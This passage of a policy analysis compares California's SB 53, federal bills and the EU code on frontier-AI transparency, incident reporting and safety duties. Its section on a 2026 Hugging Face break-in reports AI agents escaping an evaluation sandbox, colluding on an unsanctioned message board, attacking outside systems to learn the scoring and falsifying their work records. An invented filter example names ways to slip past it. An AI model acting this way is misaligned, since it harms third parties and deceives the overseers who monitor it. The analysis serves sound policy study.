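Industry's reaction was mixed. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reported that the trade group TechNet supports federal transparency rules in general. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, said companies might be wary of leaving the details to an agency that critics call politicised. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, thought the bill would mainly create new opportunities for lawsuits. He has a point, because a list of data sources would help copyright plaintiffs.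 How much this counts against the bill depends on whether one thinks those plaintiffs deserve to win.

### Who sees what in the EU

The EU asks for the most detail about training, but only selected readers can see most of it. Signatories to the code of practice fill in a documentation form for each general-purpose model. The form covers the model's architecture and size, the design of the training process, the origin and cleaning of the data, the computing power and the energy consumption. It also specifies who may receive each answer. Businesses that build the model into their own products, for example, can see the type and origin of the data but not the computing or energy figures.

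| EU document | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Summary of training content | The public |
| Model documentation form | Business customers, for the items they need; the EU's AI Office and national regulators, on request, for the rest |
| Safety framework | AI Office |
| Report on a model's risks and safeguards | AI Office, normally by the time of release |
| Shortened framework and risk report | The public, but only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |

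The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The code encourages companies to consider publishing parts of the documentation form but doesn't require it.

The AI Act itself, not the code, requires a public summary of training content. Under the Commission's template, developers list the main datasets and the most heavily scraped websites, usually the top 10% by volume of content. They report the amount of text much less precisely, by choosing one of three bands, the highest of which starts at 10 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, would fall in the same band as a model trained on five times as many.

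Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* contrasts SB 53's public reports with the EU's disclosures to regulators. That contrast is fair for safety documents but reversed for training data, where the EU requires a public summary and SB 53 requires nothing.

### False and misleading statements

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The prohibition isn't limited to the documents developers must publish, so it seems to cover press releases and conference speeches too.

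The July FRONTIER Act's rule against false statements covers only the transparency report. A developer may not "knowingly" make an inaccurate statement or convey a false impression in the report about any subject it must address. Knowingly giving the wrong release date would violate the rule, though California would probably treat that error as immaterial. An executive who gave a false account of a model's dangers on television wouldn't violate it, but other laws on deception might apply.

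Both texts excuse a statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was also reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company reports that its model failed a test of its ability to help with biological weapons, when the testing software had crashed and recorded every answer as a failure. If staff had run the usual checks and found nothing wrong, the exception should protect the company. If an engineer had reported the crash and managers published the result without looking into it, the managers may have sincerely believed the result, but they would struggle to show that the statement was reasonable.

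California could then seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Under the July federal text, the government would first have to prove that the company knew the statement was inaccurate, and showing that it ignored an engineer's warning may not be enough. The good-faith exception adds little to the federal rule, because a company that knowingly publishes a falsehood can hardly be acting in good faith.

The good-faith exception was one of several concessions to opponents of SB 53 in the bill's last weeks. The committee's list of amendments also includes a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The exception still has a decent rationale. Evaluations of frontier models often turn out to be wrong, and if honest mistakes were punishable, lawyers would advise companies to publish as little as possible about their results.

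### Redactions

SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The published version must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as possible without revealing the protected information. The developer must keep the original text for five years but doesn't have to send it to the state. Officials, like the public, therefore can't check the justification against the original unless an investigation uncovers it.

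The July FRONTIER Act has similar rules with two important differences. A developer that redacts must send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, so that at least one outsider can check whether the developer justified the redactions honestly. The bill also adds the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" to the permitted grounds for redaction, which is odd because a framework largely describes those mechanisms. A developer that read the phrase broadly could redact most of the description of its safeguards.

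A large developer would also have to publish a redacted report of its yearly compliance audit. The bill contradicts itself on which version the Under Secretary receives. One provision specifies the redacted report, while the general rule requires an unredacted copy of anything a developer publishes with redactions.

H.R. 8094 permits redactions for security, public safety, national security and compliance with federal law, but doesn't mention trade secrets. Beyer told Bloomberg Government that the sponsors don't want companies to give away their "secret sauce". The bill seems to protect trade secrets by asking only for summaries and broad descriptions, so their protection would depend largely on the FTC's drafting. Companies could also redact what they submit to the FTC, so the agency might never see the full text.

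### Secrets for rivals, details for attackers

In September 2025 three industry groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, told legislators that SB 53 still endangered trade secrets and sensitive security information, even though it allowed redactions. They argued that the law shouldn't require developers to disclose anything containing such information, rather than making them justify redactions. They also quoted the California Report, which says companies can safely publish general details about risks but should handle specific vulnerabilities carefully and first warn those who can fix them.

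How strong the objection is depends on the kind of entry. Take an invented capability threshold from a safety framework:

> We treat a model as dangerous in biology if beginners who use it complete 30% more steps of a harmless practice task than beginners who use only web search. We will not release such a model without the safeguards in part 4.

A rival learns where the company sets its threshold and roughly how it runs the trial. That might save the rival some design work, but it wouldn't help it build a better model. An attacker learns that the company worries about biological weapons, which was already known. The entry is still valuable to outsiders. If the transparency report gives a result of 29%, they can see how close the model came to the threshold, and if the company later raises the threshold to 50%, they can ask why. The company could reasonably redact detailed results, such as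 a table showing the exact steps at which the model helped beginners most, because they would be useful to someone planning an attack.

Now take an invented description of a safeguard:

> A filter scans the first 2,000 words of each conversation and blocks requests about any of 40 listed pathogens. It checks text in languages other than English only if the account has been flagged before.

The objection is right here, because an attacker could open a new account, write in Finnish and put the request after the two-thousandth word. If the entry also explained how the company built the filter, a rival might save months of work. Publishing the list of holes would save attackers time before the company could fix them, even if, as some security experts would argue, a safeguard this fragile is a bad one and attackers would find the holes by trial and error anyway.

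The company doesn't have to choose between printing this entry and printing nothing. It could publish the following instead:

> An automated filter checks conversations for help with biological weapons. Outside testers got past it in 3 of 1,000 attempts. [Redacted: coverage and settings of the filter, to protect public safety.]

From this version, the public can learn how well the safeguard worked in a test, while attackers learn very little about how to beat it. It would satisfy SB 53, because the law only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" mitigation. The industry groups themselves acknowledged that earlier amendments had changed the level of detail the framework needed. Their alternative would protect the same secrets, but readers couldn't tell that anything was missing.

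Redaction can still hide too much. The same company could also black out the failure rate, and readers couldn't tell whether it was protecting the public or itself. Sending the original to an official, as the July FRONTIER Act requires, is the better answer to that problem, but it creates a collection of sensitive documents that hackers and foreign governments would want. The industry groups raised this danger about California's confidential risk summaries. Section 4 of the July text allows only officials who need to know to see incident and internal-risk reports, but that rule doesn't cover the unredacted copies of published documents.

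The trade-secret argument is much stronger for training disclosure than for either of the invented entries. A company's exact data mix, filtering methods and reinforcement learning tasks are among the things a competitor would most like to copy, and they would be less useful to the public than a failure rate. AB 2013 has no trade-secret exception and H.R. 8094 doesn't list trade secrets as a ground for redaction, so both protect companies mainly by requiring only general descriptions. The EU can require more detail in its documentation form because most of the answers go to a regulator.

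## What must be reported to government in confidence

SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act each create two confidential channels for reporting to government. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a model causing deaths after its developer loses control of it. Large developers must also send regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. It is unclear whether Trahan's November revision keeps either channel.

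### Why the public doesn't see these reports

A report written days after a break-in may describe a vulnerability that nobody has fixed yet. The findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) justify confidentiality on roughly these grounds, stating that publishing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Confidentiality probably also makes companies more candid, since competitors and journalists can't obtain the reports through a public records request.

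But the exemption from California's records law has no end date, so the public still couldn't request details that would help an attacker in July but may be harmless by the following spring. Instead, the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency, must produce a yearly report from January 2027 with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. There are so few frontier developers that OES will struggle to give specifics without identifying the company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* contrasts this with California's data breach rule, which requires hacked companies to disclose breaches publicly.

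### Summaries of risk from internal use

A company does not have to publish a transparency report on a model while it uses the model only internally. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers publish their risk assessments for such models, but legislators replaced that requirement with confidential summaries to OES. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of the requirement among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

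In California, large developers must send Cal OES a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and submit to it in writing. The July FRONTIER Act has the same three-month default, but the Under Secretary would have to agree to any other schedule. Developers can already submit both the summaries and incident reports to Cal OES confidentially by following the instructions on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

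SB 53 requires developers to submit a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that does no assessments has nothing to submit. The developer's safety framework must cover internal risks, which reduces this problem, but the developer decides how demanding the assessments are. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that this kind of reporting duty encourages companies to skip assessments or do them less rigorously unless the law sets minimum requirements.

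SB 53 also restricts who in government sees the internal-use summaries. OES and the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the clause that allows this doesn't mention the summaries. The yearly public report doesn't cover them either. Legislators accepted these summaries in place of a public document, and they may never see them. Under the July FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could opt in to receive both the summaries and the incident reports.

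### What counts as a critical safety incident

The two texts list the same four reporting triggers, but they differ on whether a developer must report stolen weights or a loss of control even if no one has been hurt.

| Trigger | SB 53 | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation | Only if death or bodily injury results | Always |
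| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Always | Always |
| The developer loses control of a model | Only if this causes death or bodily injury | Always |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Only outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Same |

The second trigger doesn't require death or injury; property damage is enough. But officials would hardly need a report to learn about an event large enough to meet the definition of catastrophic risk. Deception is the only trigger in California that can apply before anyone suffers harm.

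If a developer discovered that a foreign intelligence service had copied its frontier model's weights, the July FRONTIER Act would give it three days to report the theft. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury, which the developer may never learn about because the thieves can run the model on their own computers. This is a serious gap, because an early warning could help officials watch for attacks that use the model.

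Legislators created the gap deliberately. The California Assembly's September 2025 analysis records that they limited some categories of incident to events that actually cause harm, again in response to opponents. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term the same way SB 53 does, according to Arnold and Llerena.

### Deadlines

SB 53 requires developers to report an incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. The report needs only the date, the reasons it qualifies as an incident, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

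The 24-hour rule is weaker than it looks, because it applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. If thieves take a model's weights and seem about to use them in an attack, the rule doesn't apply until someone has been hurt.

The July FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report an incident to the Under Secretary. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the June draft had allowed 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer has enough information to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a company couldn't delay the deadline by waiting for its investigation to finish. Developers would have 24 hours to report imminent dangers to a law enforcement agency. The U.S. House text makes this an exception to the 72-hour rule. Read literally, it would let a developer report the most urgent incidents to law enforcement and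 never tell the Under Secretary, which is presumably not what the sponsors want.

New York's final RAISE Act also sets a 72-hour deadline, and Illinois's SB 315 appears to do the same. The EU code varies the deadline with the type of harm:

- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- 10 days for a death;
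- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

These are deadlines for a first report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Reporting in stages suits serious incidents better than a single deadline, since a company rarely understands what happened within the first few days. SB 53 allows developers to amend their reports but doesn't require them to.

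### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was the first major test of these definitions. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of its models' hacking ability and had switched off the safeguards that normally block such behaviour. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but some got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible.

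METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed independent account of the agents' conduct. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Many of them had tasks that a mistake in the test had made impossible to complete honestly.

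The investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could redact non-public information, although METR states that the report notes any redaction important to its conclusions. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response to the incident. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

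Assuming the models exceeded the computing threshold, two of the four triggers are easy to rule out under both texts. As far as is publicly known, nobody stole or altered a frontier model's weights, and the damage was far below the level of a catastrophe.

SB 53's loss-of-control trigger doesn't apply, because nobody died or was injured. The July FRONTIER version very probably would, since hundreds of agents spent days doing things OpenAI had tried to prevent. The bill doesn't define loss of control, so OpenAI could argue that it never lost control because it could have shut the agents down at any time. That argument would be hard to defend for the period before OpenAI knew what its agents were doing.

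That leaves deception, the only trigger that might have applied in California. It has several conditions, and all of them must be met.

One condition for reporting is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena analysed the case in July, there was no public information on whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR later found that the agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own work, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsified entries, all of them small. Anyone who relied on those records to monitor the agents would have been misled, so it wouldn't be very convincing for OpenAI to reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than the people monitoring them.

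The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads this as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, and the wording supports them, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, whereas OpenAI's evaluation was designed to elicit hacking. The exclusion would cover a test that invites a model to lie to its supervisors. The exclusion applies only to the deception trigger, so it would not affect a report of lost control under the July FRONTIER Act.

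The hardest condition to meet is that the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt that it did, because the incident caused no physical injury and only limited financial harm, far short of mass casualties. But a reasonable official could decide either way, because the definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and this incident involved both.

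Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" (Mission Local, 2026). METR published its evidence of falsified records 16 days later, which makes the case for the deception trigger somewhat stronger.

The New York and Illinois definitions would create the same uncertainty, though neither law was in force in July. The EU code probably covers a breach like this one as a serious cybersecurity incident. However, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible as an internal research prototype not intended for release, and lawyers could dispute whether the EU's duties cover such a model.

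A reporting duty might not have informed officials much earlier. If OpenAI discovered its role only on the day it disclosed it publicly, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 24 July and California's 15-day deadline on 5 August. The greater benefit would have been that officials could count on hearing about the incident even if OpenAI had preferred not to disclose it.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Its proposed definition covers conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would include the Hugging Face break-in but not a model that escaped its test environment and did damage only inside OpenAI, though such an escape could be just as informative about the risk.

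### Whistleblowers

If a company doesn't report an incident, officials may depend on an employee to tell them. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from silencing or punishing "covered employees" who report certain concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. These provisions don't protect employees who go to a newspaper. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

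Large developers must also provide an internal channel for employees to make anonymous reports. They must update the employee who made a report every month on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, withholding each report from anyone accused in it.

An employee who is punished for reporting a concern can sue. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law's other duties, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

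These protections are strong, but they apply only to covered employees, the few people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the computers used for evaluations might be the first to notice an escape and still not qualify. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations but may not protect reports of dangers that break no law.

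Legislators removed contractors from the protections late in the process. That matters because outside specialists do some of the most sensitive testing of frontier models. The three investigators at OpenAI, for instance, weren't its employees.

Even a covered employee might not have been protected for raising concerns about the Hugging Face break-in. If the incident wasn't reportable, OpenAI didn't violate SB 53 by failing to report it. The employee would then have needed good reason to believe that the company was breaking its own safety framework or that the danger was specific and substantial enough to qualify for protection.

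The July FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower provisions. The June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), lists them in its table of contents. Leaving them out weakens the July bill's broader incident triggers, because the government would have fewer ways to learn that a company had failed to report an incident.

### Too many reports or too few

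Broad triggers could produce so many trivial reports that officials overlook an important one. An OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The July FRONTIER Act is more exposed to this problem because its first trigger, read literally, covers an employee who opens a file of model weights the day after her access expired. The bill lets the Under Secretary ask for more information in each report but gives no clear power to exempt trivial incidents.

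Arnold and Llerena answer that short reports are little burden, so a law can require many of them and save detailed follow-up for the serious ones. Where rapid reporting would interfere with fixing the problem, a company could send a brief notice first and the details later. They also want regulators to have the power to adjust the reporting triggers as they learn which events are informative. That seems the best remedy for the expired-access example, which a regulator could exempt in one sentence.

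So far there is more evidence of under-reporting. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents after OpenAI did, and none of the incidents triggered SB 53. Mission Local also describes a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. The public learned of it from Reuters in September. The companies didn't necessarily break the law, since the incidents may not have met its definition, but officials could not rely on the law to learn of them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

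SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report incidents, but its civil penalties apply only to large ones. The July FRONTIER Act would fine any frontier developer up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on what officials could learn from an event. A developer would report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security, whether or not anyone was harmed. A House bill of 25 June 2026 would similarly require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

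Better reports would achieve little if the officials who receive them couldn't understand or act on them. OES specialises in emergencies such as earthquakes and wildfires, and SB 53 gives it no power of its own to demand more than the short report. After the Hugging Face break-in, outside experts wanted to know how difficult the escape had been, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether there had been earlier warnings. California's form has no questions about any of these. The state can investigate in other ways, and Attorney General Rob Bonta has opened an inquiry into the hack.

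Arnold and Llerena suggest giving agencies investigative powers and expert staff, using outside auditors to establish the facts, and sharing reports with the federal government, which has more expertise in national security. SB 53 partly provides for a federal role by letting OES accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict, even if California then receives no reports. The July FRONTIER Act would send reports to a more natural recipient, an Under Secretary who specialises in AI security, but that office doesn't exist yet and would have to recruit people who can earn far more at the companies they would oversee.

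## From keeping one's own promises to meeting an outside standard

Prompt reporting means officials learn of a danger, but the developer is still free to run the system. Safety duties restrict that freedom. They differ mainly in who decides what is safe enough, and can be roughly ranked by strength on that basis.

| Duty | Key wording | Where it appears | Who decides what is safe enough |
|---|---|---|---|
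| Publish a safety framework | "clearly and conspicuously publish" | SB 53, final RAISE Act, SB 315, July FRONTIER Act | The developer |
| Comply with it | "write, implement, comply with" | The same four | The developer |
| Include minimum contents | "minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks" | July FRONTIER Act | The developer, within a regulator's limits |
| Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | Risks must be "acceptable" | EU code | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision |
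| Take reasonable care or avoid unreasonable risk | "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | RAISE Act as first passed; similar duties in SB 1047 and the Senate draft of September 2026 | A court, in the end |
| Meet government standards | "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" | SAFE AI Act | A government agency |

### Promises the developer writes

All three state laws require a company to comply with its framework as well as publish it. If the framework promises tests by two outside teams before every release, and the company releases a model after only one team has tested it, the company has met its duty to publish but broken its duty to comply, even if the model is harmless. A company with a weak framework can keep every promise in it and still release a dangerous model without breaking either duty.

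The July FRONTIER Act would let a regulator constrain what developers promise. The Under Secretary's rules on minimum contents would have to address all nine required topics, and the U.S. House text calls for a review of the rules every year. The effect depends on how the Under Secretary interprets "minimum requirements". A modest rule might require every framework to give a measurable threshold for help with biological weapons, while a stricter one might set the threshold and forbid the release of models that exceed it. Since large developers must comply with their frameworks, the stricter rule would amount to a federal safety standard, and companies would probably argue in court that Congress never authorised one.

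This power sounded broader in the June draft, which would have let the Secretary of Commerce set "minimum quality standards" by rule, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It is unclear whether the November revision keeps the July rule on minimum contents. Hashim and colleagues describe the revision as having no binding federal safety standards, which could be true with a modest version of the rule or without one.

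The EU code requires signatories to decide in advance how they will judge whether each systemic risk is acceptable, normally by defining measurable tiers of model capability. They must allow a safety margin, and they may develop, release or use the model only if the risk is acceptable. SB 53, by contrast, requires a developer to describe how it decides whether to go ahead, but that process could in principle never lead it to stop.

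The EU code is weaker than an outside standard because the developer still chooses the criteria. But the AI Office can question whether those criteria are appropriate, and the AI Act's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk applies whatever the developer has written. The code is therefore stronger than a rule on minimum contents and slightly weaker than a general ban on unreasonable risk.

### Reasonable care and unreasonable risk

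A general duty of care applies regardless of what the developer has promised. SB 1047 paired its ban on unreasonably risky releases with a duty to take "reasonable care" in putting safeguards in place. A developer could fulfill that duty and still violate the ban. Suppose a developer has taken every precaution that experts recommend, and its model still has a 2% chance of enabling an attack that kills thousands of people. The developer has arguably taken reasonable care, but it may still have to withhold the model because the remaining risk could be unreasonable.

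"Reasonable care" comes from negligence law, where a court asks what a careful person would have done given how likely and serious the harm was and how burdensome it would have been to prevent. Applied to frontier AI, the duty covers dangers nobody thought to list and becomes more demanding as better safeguards appear, but a developer may learn what it required only after something has gone wrong. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) explains that Colorado's AI Act of 2024 also used reasonable care, to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. Courts can draw on decades of discrimination cases to apply that duty, but they have no comparable body of cases on how carefully a company should test whether its model could help someone misuse a pathogen. Industry custom could offer some guidance, but the few companies in a position to set it have a strong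 incentive to keep it inexpensive.

When New York amended the RAISE Act, it dropped both a duty to implement "appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk and the ban on releasing models that posed such a risk. ZwillGen reports that the maximum fines were originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments cut them to $1 million and $3 million.

The amendment did strengthen the bill in one way, by lowering the casualty threshold for critical harm to 50. The original had defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Hochul's complaint that the bill lacked specificity also has some merit, since a phrase like "unreasonable risk" is vague. Still, the final version mostly holds a developer responsible for following its own document, whereas the original would have held it responsible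 for the danger its model posed.

The idea returned in Congress in September 2026, when Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would create a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays Reuters reporting. Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. That is weaker than a duty to prevent them, but the wording may be an aide's paraphrase, since the negotiators had published no text. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) judged in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that a deal on the bill was a long way off.

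The phrase "duty of care" can also refer to a much narrower duty. The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes a duty to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users. Most victims of an engineered epidemic or an attack on a power grid would not be users of the model that made it possible.

### Standards written by government

Under the SAFE AI Act, frontier models would have to meet safety standards set by the government. The draft gives much of this work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. A developer couldn't defend itself by citing its own framework or arguing that it had been as careful as its competitors.

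Two of the powers that Hashim and colleagues quote from the draft are new in this field. CAISI could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and it could require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Both address the possibility that AI systems will do more and more of the research that produces their successors. Progress could then become so fast that a developer's evidence about one model is of little use in judging the next, and the people nominally in charge may no longer understand the changes they approve.

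To limit growth in capability, a company might measure the longest software task its models complete reliably and agree that no new model may more than double that length until staff have repeated the main safety tests. A limit on inputs could cap the computing power available to AI agents that run experiments without supervision. Inputs are easier to count, but a company that finds a more efficient method can make a large jump in capability without using more of them. A capability limit catches that jump, though perhaps only after the company has trained the model.

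Under the draft, companies would have to "specify" the bounds as well as keep to them, which suggests that the developer might propose the number. If CAISI had to accept whatever the developer proposed, this part of the bill would be closer to a promise than to a standard. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI's powers would be strong enough to effectively ban fully automated AI research. Their main criticism of the bill is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

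### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The July FRONTIER Act contains an outside standard of another kind. It defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. The most natural way to apply this is to compare expected values. A model passes if:

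expected benefit > probability of catastrophe × size of the harm

The alternative is a fixed ceiling on the probability of catastrophe, regardless of the benefits. None of the main US proposals sets one, but such ceilings exist in other fields. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

| | General assistant | Specialist tool |
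|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | $50 billion | $20 million |
| Chance of catastrophe | 1% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Harm if it happens | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Expected harm | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Benefit test | Passes | Fails |
| Ceiling of 1 in 10,000 | Fails | Passes |

The general assistant passes the benefit test by five to one, although its chance of causing a catastrophe is a hundred times the ceiling. It would still pass at any chance below 5%. The specialist tool is 200 times less likely to cause a catastrophe, but it fails the benefit test because it isn't useful enough to justify even that small risk.

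The idea behind the test is sensible. A model that helps find vaccines may prevent more deaths than it threatens, and a fixed ceiling would block it anyway. Drug regulators also approve treatments with dangerous side effects when the benefits are large enough. But the patient who bears a drug's risks usually gets its benefits too, and can refuse to take it. Most of the people who might die in a catastrophe caused by a frontier model would have had no say in the model's release, and the July definition weighs their losses against other people's gains.

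The test also depends heavily on the forecast benefit, which the developer is best placed to estimate. If the general assistant's developer forecasts $100 billion of benefit instead of $50 billion, the tolerable chance of catastrophe doubles to 10%. Companies already produce optimistic forecasts for investors. An outside assessor could challenge the developer's forecast, but would need to be good at economics as well as testing models.

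The bill gives no figure for the value of a human life. US agencies often use about $13 million per life saved when they weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. On that basis, a 1% chance of a million deaths has an expected cost of $130 billion, and the general assistant would fail the benefit test. A disaster that killed everyone would cost around $100,000 trillion, so the same model would fail unless the chance was below about one in two million. The test is therefore stricter than a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 for the very worst outcomes, and its result depends on which catastrophes the assessor counts.

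One gap in the definition seems easier to fix than these: a developer could pass without adopting a cheap and effective safeguard. Suppose a $100 million filter would cut the general assistant's risk from 1% to 0.1%. The filter would prevent $9 billion in expected harm, 90 times its cost, and a court applying the usual negligence reasoning would probably call omitting it careless. The model would still pass the July definition without the filter, because its benefits already outweigh its risk. Requiring developers to adopt any safeguard that clearly costs less than the harm it prevents would close the gap.

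Judging models one at a time also misses their combined risk. Ten models could all pass the test even if each carried an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would then be about 9.6%. A fixed ceiling has the same weakness, but for ten models at 1 in 10,000 each, the combined risk is only about 0.1%.

Nobody can currently measure these probabilities well. If an assessor's estimate for the general assistant ranges from 0.1% to 10%, the expected harm is between $1 billion and $100 billion, so the model could pass or fail. A ceiling doesn't solve this, since it's at least as hard to show that a risk is below 1 in 10,000. Assessors would probably judge instead whether the safeguards look adequate for the abilities a model has shown, and the benefit test would matter mainly when they explained a decision to allow a risky model.

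Independent verification organizations would use the test to assess very large developers. The penalty clauses for those assessments cover failing to hire an assessor, withholding information and misreporting the developer's response, but not failing the test itself. A developer could therefore receive a bad assessment, describe a response that the assessor finds inadequate, and owe no fine for the shortfall. The public would still see a redacted version of the report, and the government could step in if the danger was imminent.

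It is unclear whether the November revision keeps the benefit test. Trahan released a section-by-section summary on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to her news release, carried by Targeted News Service. The revision has no binding federal standards, but it could still include the test, because the July version used the test without making it a binding duty.

### Do binding promises reward vague ones?

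The duty to comply with one's own framework has an awkward side effect. The invented biology entry quoted earlier barred release without set safeguards once beginners using the model completed 30% more steps of a practice task. Another company might write:

> We will consider appropriate safeguards where a model shows significant capabilities of concern.

If a model scores 31% and the safeguards aren't ready, the company with the precise entry risks a fine by releasing it. The company with the vaguer entry could release the same model after a short meeting. A lawyer asked to reduce legal risk would recommend the vaguer entry, so a law meant to make promises reliable could lead companies to promise less.

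Companies' frameworks differed a good deal. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* points out that Meta's required mitigations only if a model had all the abilities needed for a threat to materialise, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic might act on partial signs. One company could therefore pause a model while another released a very similar one. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI wrote this provision months before SB 53 became law, so fear of penalties is clearly not the only reason companies hedge their promises.

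Within this type of law, the best remedy for vague commitments is to require minimum contents. A regulator could require each framework to set measurable thresholds, name the test for them, and state what the company will do if a model crosses one. A vaguer framework would then be unlawful from the start. SB 53 doesn't give a regulator this power, but its list of topics offers some protection, since a framework that doesn't really describe how the company sets its thresholds may not satisfy the statute.

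Supporters can also point to the duty to publish reasons for changes, which makes it embarrassing for a developer to replace a specific promise with a vague one and gives journalists and customers something to ask about. The duty doesn't help if the framework was vague from the start. Under the July FRONTIER Act, it would apply only to changes in a framework already published under the act. Existing developers would have a year after enactment to publish, and during that year they could weaken their current voluntary frameworks without having to explain why.

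The objection supports adding a standard the developer didn't write. Under the RAISE Act as first passed, for example, a company would have gained very little by drafting its protocol vaguely, because the ban on unreasonable risk applied regardless of what the protocol contained. The objection doesn't show that voluntary promises are better, since a company can drop even a precise one whenever it becomes expensive.

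### Government standards now or later

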